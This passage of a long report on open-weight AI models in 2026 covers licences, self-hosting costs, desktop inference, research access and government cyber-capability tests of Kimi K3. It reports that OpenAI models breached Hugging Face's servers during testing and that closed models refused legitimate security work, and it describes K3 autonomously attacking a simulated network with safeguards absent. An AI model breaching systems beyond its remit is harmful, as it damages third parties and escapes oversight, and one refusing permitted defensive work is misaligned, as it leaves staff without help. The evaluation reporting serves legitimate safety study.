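Z.ai's terms have a different purpose. The company released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, according to Bansal's *First Look*, but wrote its own licence for GLM-5.3. Hosts in groups with more than $10 billion in revenue must pass a security review whose contents Z.ai decides, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had delayed releasing the weights because of the model's skill at cyberattacks. The revenue threshold is an odd way to address that concern, because it exempts small hosts, which may have the weakest monitoring. The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash is available under the MIT licence.

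Other developers have used standard permissive licences. DeepSeek released V4 Pro under MIT, and 腾讯科技 reports that Tencent's Hy4 preview and StepFun's Step 3.7 Flash are under Apache 2.0. A cloud company unhappy with Moonshot's terms can sell access to these models instead and keep all the revenue.

### Which hosts the terms favour

K3's conditions also cover companies much smaller than the largest clouds they seem aimed at. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" and says that almost every cloud platform reselling models already exceeds it. One exception is SiliconFlow, whose revenue in 2025 was less than half that amount.

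Hosts somewhat above $20 million are probably in the worst position. They need an agreement as much as Amazon does, but they don't have millions of business customers to offer Moonshot, and they can't easily give up one of the most popular models. The licence doesn't oblige Moonshot to agree, or to offer every host the same terms, so Moonshot can choose who competes with it.

Hosts that reach an agreement with Moonshot may gain other benefits besides permission to sell access. Together AI announced a partnership in late July that also covers Moonshot's future open models, and Modal worked with Moonshot to have K3 ready on release day. If Moonshot certifies a host, the licence also expressly exempts that host's customers from the branding condition. For a well-connected host, these benefits could offset a good part of the revenue it gives up.

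The exemption for internal use does little to offset this, because few organisations can run K3 themselves. Most users will have to go through a host, and Moonshot collects its share from hosts.

### What Moonshot can do about violations

K3's weights work whether or not a host has signed an agreement, and Moonshot can't switch off a downloaded copy. The licence gives Moonshot no right to inspect a host's records, and it doesn't specify which country's law applies or what happens when someone breaks the terms. To enforce the terms, Moonshot would have to sue, probably for copyright infringement or breach of contract, and might first have to persuade a court that copyright protects numbers produced by a training process.

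A lawsuit is still a real threat to a company like Amazon, which advertises the models it sells, has assets a court can seize, and would not want its customers to wonder whether they were using the model legally. Moonshot can also leave an uncooperative host out of its early releases, which costs far less than suing.

A small host in another country could rename a fine-tuned copy of K3 and sell access to it for some time before Moonshot noticed. The licence covers modified versions, but Moonshot would have to prove where the model came from and estimate how many tokens the host had sold. The licence is almost useless against someone who runs K3 privately to commit crimes. The hosting and branding conditions don't apply to them, and the requirement to obey the law adds little to the laws they are already breaking.

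## Mistral Large 4: organisations that run the model themselves

Moonshot lets organisations use Kimi K3 internally for free, but Mistral made internal use the main selling point of Large 4. When it published the weights in October 2026, it offered the model to businesses and governments that want to run it on machines they control.

### Who the model is for

Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, says that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare ask the company above all for "business continuity" and worry about losing access to closed models (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). A recent example came in June 2026, when a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for nearly three weeks.

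Some customers also can't send their data outside their organisation. Dotson (2026) notes in *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4* that a company can run the model behind its own firewall and process sensitive data without sharing it.

Security teams have a third reason, which is that closed models often refuse to help them. Mistral says Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero on one test of reproducing and patching real software flaws because they decline the task. Nolan reports that during testing in July, OpenAI models breached the servers of Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish their weights. Hugging Face's staff tried to respond with Anthropic's models, but these refused much of the work, so the staff switched to an open model from Z.ai.

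None of these reasons is specific to Large 4. Stock's point that nobody can cut off a published model also applies to DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 32 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a general measure, compared with 26 for Large 4, and its files are half the size. An organisation that only wanted the most capable model for its hardware would probably choose DeepSeek's. Large 4 appeals to those that won't use a Chinese model. Stock, who is selling the alternative, argues that Chinese models could be subject to future export controls or could leak a company's secrets.

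There is little public evidence of who has adopted Large 4. Booz Allen, an American consulting firm that works mainly for the US government, tested how well it finds security flaws in source code. In a statement that Mistral published with the weights, the firm said it could tailor the model for clients with strict rules on where their data may go. The statement is a good sign of interest, but it describes a test rather than adoption. The weights have been out for only five weeks, and a bank or ministry that runs the model to keep its affairs private has little reason to announce it.

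### What the licence allows

*Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the terms as a modified MIT licence with one large exception. A company that sells access to models, directly or through an affiliate, needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use of Large 4. Mistral set no revenue threshold, so the start-up with $19 million in revenue that could host K3 freely would need a licence to host Large 4. The exemptions for internal use and for products with the model built in are much the same as K3's.

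A hospital can therefore use Large 4 to summarise its patients' records without asking permission. It is less clear whether a health authority needs permission to run one copy for several legally separate hospitals and let their staff type whatever they like. As with K3, this depends on whether outsiders have meaningful control over the inputs, and Cornelißen points out that the licence doesn't specify how much control counts as meaningful. A university computing centre that serves other universities would face the same question, although the rule might not apply if the service is free and therefore not commercial.

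### Hardware

The main release of Large 4 stores its 1.05 trillion parameters at 8 bits each, in 1.06 TB of files, according to Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026). A node of eight H200s has 1,128 GB of memory, which would hold the weights but leave less than 9 GB per accelerator for conversations and working space. vLLM's recipe uses two nodes of H200s or one node of B300s.

Mistral also published a smaller version with the experts at 4 bits. It takes 610 GB and, in Mistral's own tests, lost no accuracy. One node of B200s can run it, and Cornelißen cites SGLang documentation that lists four GB300s as enough. If each GB300 rents for $7.19 an hour, the same as a B300, this deployment would cost about $29 an hour, or $250,000 a year.

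That is still too much for many small organisations. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading*, argue that many users run open-weight models only through commercial APIs because of the shortage of accelerator memory. Their program, AdaOffload, serves a modest number of simultaneous users from a server whose accelerators can't hold the whole model. It keeps the experts in the server's ordinary memory and copies of some on the accelerators. When the router picks an expert that no accelerator holds, AdaOffload can copy the weights to an accelerator, which takes time, or have the server's main processor do the calculation and send back the much smaller result. It measures how long each option takes on that server and changes the mix as the load changes.

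Across three models, it generated on average 1.9 to 15.5 times as many tokens per second as the best rival program. It can help even when a model fits in accelerator memory. On eight Nvidia L4s, which are small data-centre cards, DeepSeek V4 Flash left room for only 124,000 tokens of conversation. Setting aside half the accelerator memory for experts raised that to 1.1 million. The largest model Zheng and colleagues tested had 753 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method would work on Large 4.

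### Owning, renting or paying a host

An organisation that wants its own copy of Large 4 can buy machines, install the model on accelerators rented from a cloud company, or pay a host for a dedicated deployment, in which the host runs the model on accelerators reserved for that customer.

| | Who controls the data | Who supplies the engineers | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned machines | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation |
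| Rented accelerators | The organisation, on the cloud company's machines | The organisation, except for hardware repairs | The organisation or the cloud company |
| Dedicated deployment | The host, within the limits of a contract | The host | The host |

Only owning the chips fully resolves the worry about continuity, but an organisation has to get them first, and the US rule of November 2026 makes that harder in some countries. It also has to guess how large the next good model will be. Zheng and colleagues put DeepSeek V4 Flash at 145 GiB and its successor, V4.1 Flash, at 475 GiB, so a company that bought two H200s for the first could not fit the second on them.

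A cloud company can end a rental, or a government can order it to. The renter still has the weights and can start again elsewhere, which an Anthropic customer could not do in June. Hyperstack set up K3 from scratch in less than an hour, so an organisation with a second supplier lined up might be offline for only an afternoon.

A dedicated deployment suits a hospital that has sensitive records and nobody on staff who can serve a large model. The contract can require the data to stay in a particular country and forbid the host from retaining them. But the hospital has to trust the host to comply, and it depends on a supplier again. It could name a second host as a reserve, but with Large 4 that host would also need Mistral's permission.

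Mistral itself runs a European service for Large 4 under European law, independently of other digital service providers. This protects customers from an order to an American cloud company, but not from a decision by Mistral.

Cornelißen reports that, since the preview, Mistral has found that Large 4 could make it easier to attack other people's systems, and that the company plans to tighten the safeguards over the coming months. Mistral can apply those changes to its own API, but an organisation that runs its own copy gets them only if it installs a new version.

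### The break-even sum

Whether self-hosting saves money depends on how much the organisation uses the model:

**millions of output tokens needed per hour = rent per hour ÷ API price per million output tokens**

Hyperstack's deployment of Kimi K3 cost $64 an hour and generated 14 tokens a second. Moonshot's API charges $15 per million output tokens, so the deployment would have had to generate about 4.3 million tokens an hour, or 1,185 a second, to match the API's price.

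Large 4 runs on less hardware, but its API is also much cheaper. Mistral charges $2.10 per million output tokens. To match that price, a node of eight B300s rented at $57.52 an hour has to generate 27.4 million tokens an hour, or about 7,600 a second. Digital Matters puts the figure at about 17,000 a second, which implies a rent of about $128 an hour. An organisation that can't get a good price for its accelerators would need that higher rate.

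Mistral's API also charges for input tokens, at $0.70 per million new tokens and $0.07 per million cached ones, which lowers the throughput the node needs to break even. With Artificial Analysis' mix of seven cached and two new input tokens for each output token, a million output tokens and their input cost $3.99 through the API, and the node breaks even at about 4,000 output tokens a second.

That is still a lot for one node. The earlier estimate for a fully loaded node running DeepSeek-V3 was about 4,500 tokens a second. B300s are faster than the chips behind that estimate, but Large 4 has a third more active parameters than V3. In tests with long uncached prompts, Umans got 907 tokens a second from eight B300s running K3, which has twice as many active parameters as Large 4. A node would probably have to run at or near full load day and night.

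Few organisations can manage that. If staff use the model for 40 hours a week and the organisation pays for all 168, the node has to generate 4.2 times as much in each of those 40 hours. Two engineers to maintain it, at an assumed $200,000 a year each, add another $46 an hour.

| What the sum includes | Output tokens per second to match the API |
|---|---|
| Rent against the output price alone | 7,600 |
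| Input tokens as well | 4,000 |
| Input tokens, with use only in working hours | 16,800 |
| The same, with two engineers | 30,200 |

The workloads in the last two rows are far too large for a single node. They would need several, which would raise the rent and therefore the threshold. Releasing the node at night would remove most of the idle time, if the supplier rents by the hour and has a node free the next morning.

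Buying the hardware is considerably cheaper than renting it. A server with eight AMD MI355Xs, which has enough memory for Large 4 at 8 bits, costs up to $350,000 by the estimate used for K3. Over four years that is about $10 an hour, less than a fifth of the rent for the B300s. Before electricity and staff, the server would match the API on cost at 700 output tokens a second around the clock, or 2,900 in working hours, which a busy company might reach. Two engineers would cost more than four times as much as the server over the same period, so a company that already employs people to run such servers is in a much better position than one that has to hire them.

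Organisations that run the model themselves also risk a fall in Mistral's prices. Cornelißen notes that Mistral charged $4.18 per million output tokens when the preview began, about twice the price at release. Counting only output tokens, a rented node of B300s would have had to generate 3,800 tokens a second to break even in early October and 7,600 by the end of the month. For most organisations, the main reason to run Large 4 is therefore control of data and access, which they pay extra for.

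### How many organisations do this

Self-hosting looks much more common in surveys than the hardware costs would suggest. Cloudian's *Enterprise AI Infrastructure Survey 2026*, published in March 2026, found that nearly 79% of 203 IT decision-makers at large organisations had moved some AI work from public clouds to their own premises. Cloudian sells storage systems for that purpose. More importantly, "some AI work" could mean a fraud detector running on a single GPU, so the figure doesn't show how many organisations run a model that needs a whole node.

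In the September 2026 edition of Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 79% used open models of any size and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Among the 954 professional developers in the sample, closed models did better in larger companies, but open models did not. Larger budgets should have helped open models if hardware costs were the main obstacle. Mozilla blames a lack of good tools, and 23% of all the developers complained that open models were complex to deploy, host or scale.

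Traffic data suggest that organisations are buying access to open-weight models rather than running them themselves. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that these models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway, which passes developers' requests to many models, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. All of those tokens came through an API. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports that the host Together AI handles more than 400 trillion tokens a month, about four times what OpenRouter handled in the whole of 2025. Fireworks says it serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day.

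Fireworks also says that over 95% of its traffic goes to models specialised on customers' own data. Companies often give customisation as a reason to want open weights, and these customers got it without running any accelerators. Constellation Research hypothesises that businesses will adopt open-weight models faster than they start hosting them. The figures are consistent with this but can't confirm it, because gateways and hosts don't record the tokens that a company generates on its own hardware. Self-hosting of trillion-parameter models is probably rare, but nobody has measured how common it is.

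### What researchers need, and shared facilities

Researchers who study how models work need access to a model's internal states, which hosts don't normally sell. These are long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model reads a prompt, and that the next layer uses. Someone with the weights and enough hardware can record these numbers, change some of them and let the model continue. For example, a model might recommend a different treatment when a prompt mentions the patient's age. A researcher can run the prompt with and without the age, copy one layer's internal states from the first run into the second, and see whether the recommendation changes. Repeating this for each layer shows where in the model the age affects the recommendation.

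A commercial API usually returns only text. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) concludes that nobody can study a closed model's mechanisms through such an API. It also finds problems with simpler studies of what a model does. Developers change closed models, sometimes without announcing it. On a test of recognising prime numbers, the results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so no one can repeat the comparison. A closed service may also add hidden instructions, filters or a web search, and an outsider can't tell whether a surprising answer came from the model or from one of these additions.

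The probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers can also matter. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of medical diagnosis, where a doctor would want to know the probabilities of the second and third possibilities. A researcher can prompt the model for these, but the numbers in its reply may not match the probabilities it calculated. With the weights, the researcher can read the calculated probabilities directly.

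Paying a host for access to an open-weight model solves some of this. The researcher knows which weights the host claims to use, and other people can still run them years later. But the faults that Moonshot found in hosted copies of Kimi K2 would also spoil an experiment, and the host still doesn't give researchers access to the model's internal states. Even with the weights, researchers can't show that a behaviour came from particular training data without having that data, which developers rarely publish.

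A university that rents a node for such work will leave it idle most of the time, since an experiment may need the model for a few minutes and the researcher may then spend a week on the results. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led by Northeastern University with funding from the US National Science Foundation, reduces this waste by keeping large open models loaded on shared accelerators. Researchers submit short programs that specify which internal states to read or change, and these run inside the model. Many people can use one copy, as a host's customers do. A European counterpart, eDIF, uses the same software on a cluster at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. Its 2025 pilot study had 16 researchers and used much smaller models, the largest with about 70 billion parameters.

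Argonne National Laboratory in the United States runs a more conventional service, an API to open models on its own computers. This keeps researchers' data away from commercial hosts, but an API of this kind suits using a model more than examining its internals.

It isn't clear that any public facility yet offers a trillion-parameter model with access to its internal states. Memory need not prevent this, since the American project has hosted Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights take 810 GB at 16 bits, and Large 4 needs only about 30% more at 8 bits. The 4-bit version needs less than Llama did, although researchers would first have to check that the compression hadn't changed the behaviour they were studying.

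## Muse Spark Open: running large models on desktop computers

People who want a large model to themselves can also try running it on desktop computers. Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026 with this use in mind. The model has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, and Meta worked with Apple to make it run on two Mac Studios, Apple's most powerful desktop computers.

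### What Apple and Meta tested

A gaming graphics card has its own memory, often only 24 GB. The graphics processor in a Mac Studio can use the computer's main memory, up to 512 GB. Two Mac Studios with 512 GB each have 1,024 GB in total.

Muse Spark Open has to be compressed to fit on desktop computers. At the 16 bits per parameter that Meta used, its weights take more than 1.6 TB, according to Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026). Apple tested a 4-bit version that takes about 493 GB. One machine could barely hold that version and would have too little memory left for the calculations.

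Apple split the model between machines in two ways. In the simpler one, the first Mac runs the first half of the layers and sends the result to the second Mac, which runs the rest. With only one user, each machine is idle while the other works. The other way divides every layer among the machines, so they all work at once but have to exchange results at each layer, which requires a very fast connection. Weinbach (2025), in *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster*, explains that macOS 26.2 made the second method practical by cutting the delay when Macs exchange data over a Thunderbolt cable.

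Muse Spark Open generated just over 36 tokens a second after an 8,192-token prompt, with every layer split across four Mac Studios. That is faster than the slowest commercial host of Kimi K2.6 but much slower than the fastest. Two Macs would probably be slower than four because they have half the memory bandwidth.

Meta also tried the model on real work without an internet service. The model fixed bugs and added features in Ice Cubes, an open-source social media app, and operated a video editing program to find and crop the best moments in footage.

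Both companies have an interest in the results. Apple measured speed and power use but not the quality of the answers, so its tests don't show how much worse the answers get when the model's weights shrink from 16 bits to 4. Independent testers have had little time to check the two-machine setup. Voorhees (2026) pointed out in *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an Over 800 Billion Parameter Model* that the 512 GB Mac Studio was not yet on sale when the model came out. The first orders were due to arrive in late November or early December.

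The licence is Meta's own. Its commercial terms are limited, but Meta says they let many developers use the model for free. People without the hardware can pay for access through hosts such as Together AI, Fireworks AI and Groq.

### What the computers cost

A Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory costs at least $22,299 (Miller, 2026, *Apple reveals pricing for Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*). Meta's setup guide also allows four machines with 256 GB each, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*. The four smaller machines cost slightly less than two 512 GB machines and have twice as many processors, so they are the better purchase for this model.

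| Computers | Total memory | Price | Largest model they could hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 512 GB Mac Studio | 512 GB | $22,299 | Mistral Medium 3.5 (128 billion parameters) at 8 bits, tested |
| Four 256 GB Mac Studios | 1,024 GB | $43,196 | Muse Spark Open at 4 bits |
| Two 512 GB Mac Studios | 1,024 GB | $44,598 | Muse Spark Open at 4 bits |
| Four 512 GB Mac Studios | 2,048 GB | $89,196 | Kimi K3 as published, going by memory alone |

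Voorhees expects more consumers to be able to afford such hardware sooner than most people think. The 2026 memory shortage may end, but so far the hardware has become more expensive. In March 2025, a Mac Studio with 512 GB cost $9,499, so a pair cost about $19,000, less than half of today's price. During the shortage, Apple stopped selling the 512 GB version in March and the 256 GB version by May, then brought both back with a newer chip. According to figures from the research firm IDC, cited by TechRadar, memory costs rose by about 350% in a year.

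Few people could recover that money by saving on API charges. Mistral Large 4 is similar in size to Muse Spark Open, and Mistral's API charges $3.99 for a million output tokens with a typical amount of input. Four Macs generating 36 tokens a second continuously would take nine and a half years to produce $43,196 worth of tokens at that price. Electricity would reduce the saving. Apple measured a peak of about 300 watts per machine when running other AI models. If all four Macs draw that much and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, generating a million output tokens uses $1.39 of electricity, about a third of the API price.

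### One user and fifty

For a single user, speed is less of an obstacle than memory capacity because a sparse model reads only a small part of its weights for each token. At Apple's compression, Muse Spark Open's 42 billion active parameters take up about 25 GB, or more if the parts that every token uses are stored at higher precision. The Mac's M5 Ultra chip can read 1.2 TB of memory a second, which would allow at most 47 tokens a second on one chip. A dense model of the same size would have to read all 493 GB for each token, which would limit it to two or three tokens a second. Mistral Medium 3.5 has less than a sixth as many parameters as Muse Spark Open, but it is dense, so it reads 128 GB per token and can't exceed about nine tokens a second.

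A desktop computer provides more memory per dollar than a data-center accelerator, but less memory bandwidth. At the $32,000 that Solaiman and colleagues gave for an H200, its memory costs $227 per gigabyte, compared with $44 for the Mac. However, the H200 reads its memory four times as fast, so it provides nearly three times as much bandwidth per dollar.

Data centres overcome the cost of reading weights by sharing each reading among many users. A desktop can do this too, but with a few dozen users a sparse model gains little from it, because their tokens go to different experts. If the router picks at random, the number of different experts in use in a layer is:

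**N × (1 − (1 − k/N)^B)**

Here N is the number of experts in the layer, k is the number each token uses, and B is the number of tokens processed together. *Cascadia* (Berenbaum, Parij and Venkatachalam, 2026) gives figures for Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. Each token uses six of 256 experts, plus two shared ones, and requires reading about 27 GB at the compression used in the paper. Fifty tokens processed together would use about 178 of the 256 experts. Based on the paper's figures for the size of each part, they would require reading about 390 GB, 14 times as much as for one token.

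On a chip with the M5 Ultra's bandwidth and enough memory for the whole model, one user could therefore get up to 44 tokens a second, while fifty simultaneous users would get about three each. Real routers distribute tokens less evenly than this estimate assumes, so different users' tokens would use the same experts somewhat more often. Adding a second machine would raise both speeds but wouldn't change their ratio much.

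Fifty users would also send fifty prompts, and processing them takes a lot of arithmetic, which is a weak point of desktop computers. The M5 Ultra processes prompts up to 4.6 times as fast as the M3 Ultra, which helps with software agents that submit whole folders of code. Another solution is to split the work between machines, as DeepSeek does in its data centres. Willison describes in *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference* how EXO Labs connected an M3 Ultra Mac to a small Nvidia computer that has less bandwidth but does arithmetic faster. With the Nvidia machine processing the prompts and the Mac generating the replies, the pair ran 2.8 times as fast as the Mac alone, but the model they tested had only 8 billion parameters.

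### Eleven ordinary PCs

Berenbaum and colleagues ran Inkling on much less powerful machines. They used eleven PCs connected by ordinary gigabit Ethernet, each with 64 GB of memory and an Intel laptop-class processor with built-in graphics. One of the three researchers works for Intel.

Their system, Cascadia, stores the experts at 4 bits and most of the other weights at 8. Inkling has 66 layers, and each PC holds six of them. The first PC takes in a token, runs layers 1 to 6 and passes the result to the second PC, and so on. The eleventh PC chooses the next token and sends it back to the first. Each result is about 25 kilobytes, which gigabit Ethernet carries in a fifth of a millisecond, so the ten transfers take little of the time spent on a token. If the PCs had divided each layer among themselves, as the Macs did, they would have exchanged data many times more often, and such a slow network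 would probably have slowed them down.

This design's weakness is that a single request keeps only one PC busy at a time. When the researchers sent twelve prompts one after another, Cascadia averaged 5.68 tokens a second. It averaged 10.24 when they sent the same prompts again, because it predicts upcoming tokens from phrases it has already processed and checks several predictions at once. The lower figure is a better estimate of speed on new prompts, though Cascadia could reuse some earlier phrases in that run too.

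With more requests, all eleven PCs could work at the same time. With 88 requests in progress, output peaked at 60.29 tokens a second, more than ten times the single-request rate. But each request received only about 0.7 tokens a second, so a 500-token answer would take about 12 minutes. The system is better suited to jobs that can run overnight than to conversation. Summarising a pile of documents is one example of such a job.

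Cascadia accepts only 1,024 tokens per conversation by default. Berenbaum and colleagues raised the limit and hid a code in prompts of up to 64,000 tokens. The model found the code in all 19 measured answers. Long prompts were slow because one step of the attention calculation ran on a single thread of each PC's main processor, a problem that better software could fix.

An office may already own eleven PCs like these, but it could hardly use them for anything else while they run the model. Each PC has about 61 GiB of usable memory, and the model takes up about 52 GiB of its graphics memory alone.

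### Sixteen users and too little accelerator memory

Zheng and colleagues tested a different compromise with their program AdaOffload, which keeps some experts in a server's ordinary memory. In one test, they sent 16 simultaneous requests to servers with different numbers of Nvidia L4s. They found that offloading kept a large part of the speed the server would have had with every expert in accelerator memory.

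To choose between running a missing expert on the main processor and copying it to an accelerator, AdaOffload estimates the time for each layer as:

**time = the larger of (processor's time) and (accelerators' time + time to copy experts)**

The processor and the accelerators work at the same time, so the slower side determines the overall speed. Each side takes as long as its arithmetic or its reading of the weights, whichever is longer.

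Whether it is faster to copy an expert to the graphics card or run it on the processor depends on how many tokens need it, so a program that always does one or the other will sometimes make the slower choice. An expert the size of DeepSeek-V3's takes up 22 MB at 4 bits. Copying it over a link that carries 30 GB a second takes about 0.7 milliseconds. A processor that reads its memory at 200 GB a second can go through the same weights in 0.1 milliseconds, so for one token it is faster to use the processor. If a hundred tokens need the expert, the processor may take longer to do the arithmetic than the copy would take, which makes copying the better choice.

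Common programs for running models locally, including Ollama, use a fixed division, according to Zheng and colleagues. On reasoning tasks, AdaOffload also shortened the wait for the first token by 55% to 85% compared with the best competing program. On programming tasks for agents, it generated tokens 4.8 times as fast on average with a few simultaneous users. These gains are over other offloading programs, so they don't mean that a server with too little accelerator memory can be faster than one with plenty. They suggest that software causes much of the slowness people experience with large models at home.

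The same kind of arithmetic gives an upper limit on Kimi K3's speed on a second-hand server. The community version at about 1 bit takes 594 GB, which would fit in 768 GB of ordinary server memory. The server would have to read about 22 GB for each token, so at 200 GB a second it could generate at most nine tokens a second. This version has also lost much of the model's precision. A patient hobbyist might accept both drawbacks, but a successful attempt would show only that K3 can load on such a server.

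### Smaller models

Most people with one computer would do better to run a smaller model. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open models that fit on a single consumer graphics card matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The estimate is more than a year old, and the leading models have improved quickly since then. If the gap is still the same, open models that run on a gaming PC should match today's best closed models sometime between June and December 2027.

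That would be a much cheaper way to get this level of ability than waiting for trillion-parameter models to run on desktop computers. Meta also took this approach with Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters. SiliconANGLE reports that Meta cut the model's memory needs from about 55 GB to under 20 GB, partly by storing the weights at 4 bits, and found "minimal to no degradation on agentic tasks". The model can therefore run on one consumer graphics card. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 has a 27-billion-parameter version under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Apple ran that version uncompressed on a single Mac, using up to 68 GB of memory.

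Epoch AI's estimate relies on benchmark scores, which probably overstate the abilities of small models. Developers can tune a small model to the kinds of questions used in benchmarks, and it may then score as well as an older large model while doing worse on unusual tasks. Small models also have less room to store facts, so one that matches a larger model on mathematics problems could still contain much less information about an obscure medicine or an old programming language. The real lag is therefore likely to be longer than the measured one, and longer for some uses than others.

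A constant lag also means that home users never catch up. Someone who wants to summarise letters or draft routine code may not care, because last year's model still does those jobs well enough. The lag matters more to a company whose competitors are using the newest models.

### Who controls the software

Local users depend on the people who write the software that runs models, though not on a host. In *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, Lee, Li and Widder (2026) argue that a few companies have gained control of this software. They studied llama.cpp, a free program that runs language models on ordinary computers. Popular apps such as Ollama and LM Studio depend on it. Georgi Gerganov started llama.cpp in March 2023 so that people could run Meta's first Llama models without an expensive Nvidia card.

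Lee and colleagues collected all 7,681 changes that the project had accepted by March 2026. They sorted the changes by the files affected and identified contributors' employers from email addresses and profiles. They also read company announcements and developer discussions to understand why companies took part.

Individual contributors made about 65% of the changes in the project's first quarters and about 30% by 2026. Companies and the project's core team made most of the rest. The core team moved to Hugging Face in February 2026, when Gerganov and the other founders joined the company. llama.cpp includes tools that download models from Hugging Face's site and convert them to its own file format. Hugging Face therefore has a strong position in publishing models, preparing them for home computers and running them.

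Chip makers have influence too. About 800 of the changes supported Nvidia's chips, 420 Apple's, 280 Intel's and 130 Huawei's. Lee and colleagues consider this a risk because companies can use open software to steer people towards features that work only on their own chips.

The desktop experiments of 2026 partly support the argument. The Mac version of Muse Spark Open runs on MLX, an Apple-led software project, and MLX downloads the weights directly from Hugging Face. Cascadia's developers wrote much of their own system but relied on Intel's OpenVINO for the heavy calculations. In both cases, the chip's maker also supplied a central part of the software. Depending on one download site is also risky, as the July breach of Hugging Face's servers showed.

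But the figures on contributors are weaker evidence than they look. Individuals' share of changes can fall even as they contribute more. If they made 65 of 100 changes in one quarter and 180 of 600 in a later one, their share would fall from 65% to 30% while their output nearly tripled. A count of changes also doesn't measure who makes the decisions. And company engineers who add support for their employers' chips do work that volunteers might never have had the time or equipment to do. As a result, llama.cpp now supports 17 kinds of hardware.

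Users also have alternatives. Meta lists seven programs that run Muse Spark Open, including llama.cpp, and offers the weights through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as Hugging Face. These companies are large, but they compete with each other. Because llama.cpp and MLX are open source, other developers can copy them and continue their development if the owners make unpopular changes. A model that already works on someone's computer will keep working whatever Hugging Face decides.

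The dependence is stronger for new models with unusual designs, such as Kimi K3. Someone with four large Macs has to wait until somebody adapts the desktop software to such a model, and companies can decide which models and chips to support first. Lee and colleagues recommend public funding for this software and requirements on model compatibility. Public money could fund support for models and older machines that companies have no reason to support, but it would not lower the price of memory.

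## Whether hardware needs limit misuse: the tests of Kimi K3

Most people can't afford to run a very large model, and the cost may also stop some criminals. Kimi K3 is a good test of this idea because it needs more memory than nearly every other open-weight model, and two government institutes measured its hacking ability shortly before Moonshot published the weights.

### The July 2026 assessment

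The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested K3 together and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026. They asked K3 to turn known software flaws into working attacks and to break into a simulated company network.

The flaws came from ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model gets a version of V8 that contains a flaw, and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for up to 16 milestones, from causing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses, which gives the attacker control of the target.

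K3 reached that last stage on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading US models reached it on an average of 20. The gap is smaller if partial progress counts. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives overall scores of 76.2% for the leading US models, 32.2% for K3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. Earlier in July, CAISI had scored GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, at 40.7%. The two sets of scores aren't perfectly comparable, since GLM-5.2 got 21.4% in the earlier set, but they suggest that K3 was much closer to an ordinary US model from the spring than to the best ones.

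The simulated network, called The Last Ones, has about 20 computers, and a complete attack on it takes 32 steps. The institutes estimate that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. They gave K3 ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best US models completed it in six and seven out of ten.

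UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it initial access. Their test network had no active defenders or security software, K3 was not penalized for setting off alerts, and the designers had deliberately left a way to complete the attack. A bank would be a much harder target than this network, though a small firm that nobody monitors at night might not be.

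K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks. The institutes had switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the US models to measure what those models could do. An ordinary customer would have got much less help from the US models than the institutes did, but could have got about as much from K3. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can also remove its safeguards.

The assessment was preliminary. The institutes ran only some of their usual tests because of how K3 was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

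K3's hacking scores were low for a model that did so well at ordinary programming. The Decoder suggests that a possible reason is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on those outputs would have seen few examples of such work. This fits the July results, but so does the simpler explanation that Moonshot had put little effort into training K3 to hack. Either way, further training could remove the weakness, as K3's successor showed three months later.

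### How far open models are behind

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran its own copy of K3 on three sets of tasks. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, K3 did well on short technical problems. K3 was also the first open-weight model the company had seen solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, which tests attacks with many stages. In these attacks, a model must keep track of passwords, several systems and its own failed attempts. On FrontierCyber, where models must find new flaws in real software, K3 made some progress but did not solve any of the tasks.

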